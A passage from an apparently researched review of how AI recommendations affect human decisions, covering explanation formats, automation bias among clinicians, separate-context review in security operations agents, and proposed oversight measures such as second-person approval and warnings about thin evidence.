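| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
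| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence level with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The written reason is closest to an ordinary language-model summary. It led to the fastest decisions, and novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Asking what would change the recommendation took more effort but led to better decisions. Rajhans, who works for Palo Alto Networks, describes the guidelines from this small study as preliminary. The study gives no separate results for wrong recommendations, so the ranking may not hold for them.

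*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The problem also persisted in Qazi and colleagues' trial, where all the physicians had been trained to evaluate model output. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped a little.

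Another approach is to check the model's conclusion before a person reads it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that a model reviewing an alert in the same context could introduce new errors. A system that reviewed the conclusion in a separate context, and required stronger evidence before closing an alert, cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. The paper tested software on public datasets, and it still recommends human review of high-impact decisions.

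### Measures that are only recommended

Chanda and colleagues suggest three designs for future tests. A system could warn the reader when its search found little evidence, show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, or require an explicit check before the reader changes an answer.

Participants in Thurner and colleagues' study proposed approval by a second person, regular awareness training and models that err towards raising an alarm. Such models could worsen fatigue among analysts, since false alarms are already a major cause of it. Many participants also wanted the model to give its reasons and sources, although one warned that citations are not always reliable.

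These trials also did not test CISA's recommendation to train operators to check alternative sensors. None of them tested the effect of showing operators a list of the active alarms that a summary leaves out. A trial could measure the list's value by giving operators summaries with one alarm missing and showing the list to half of them.
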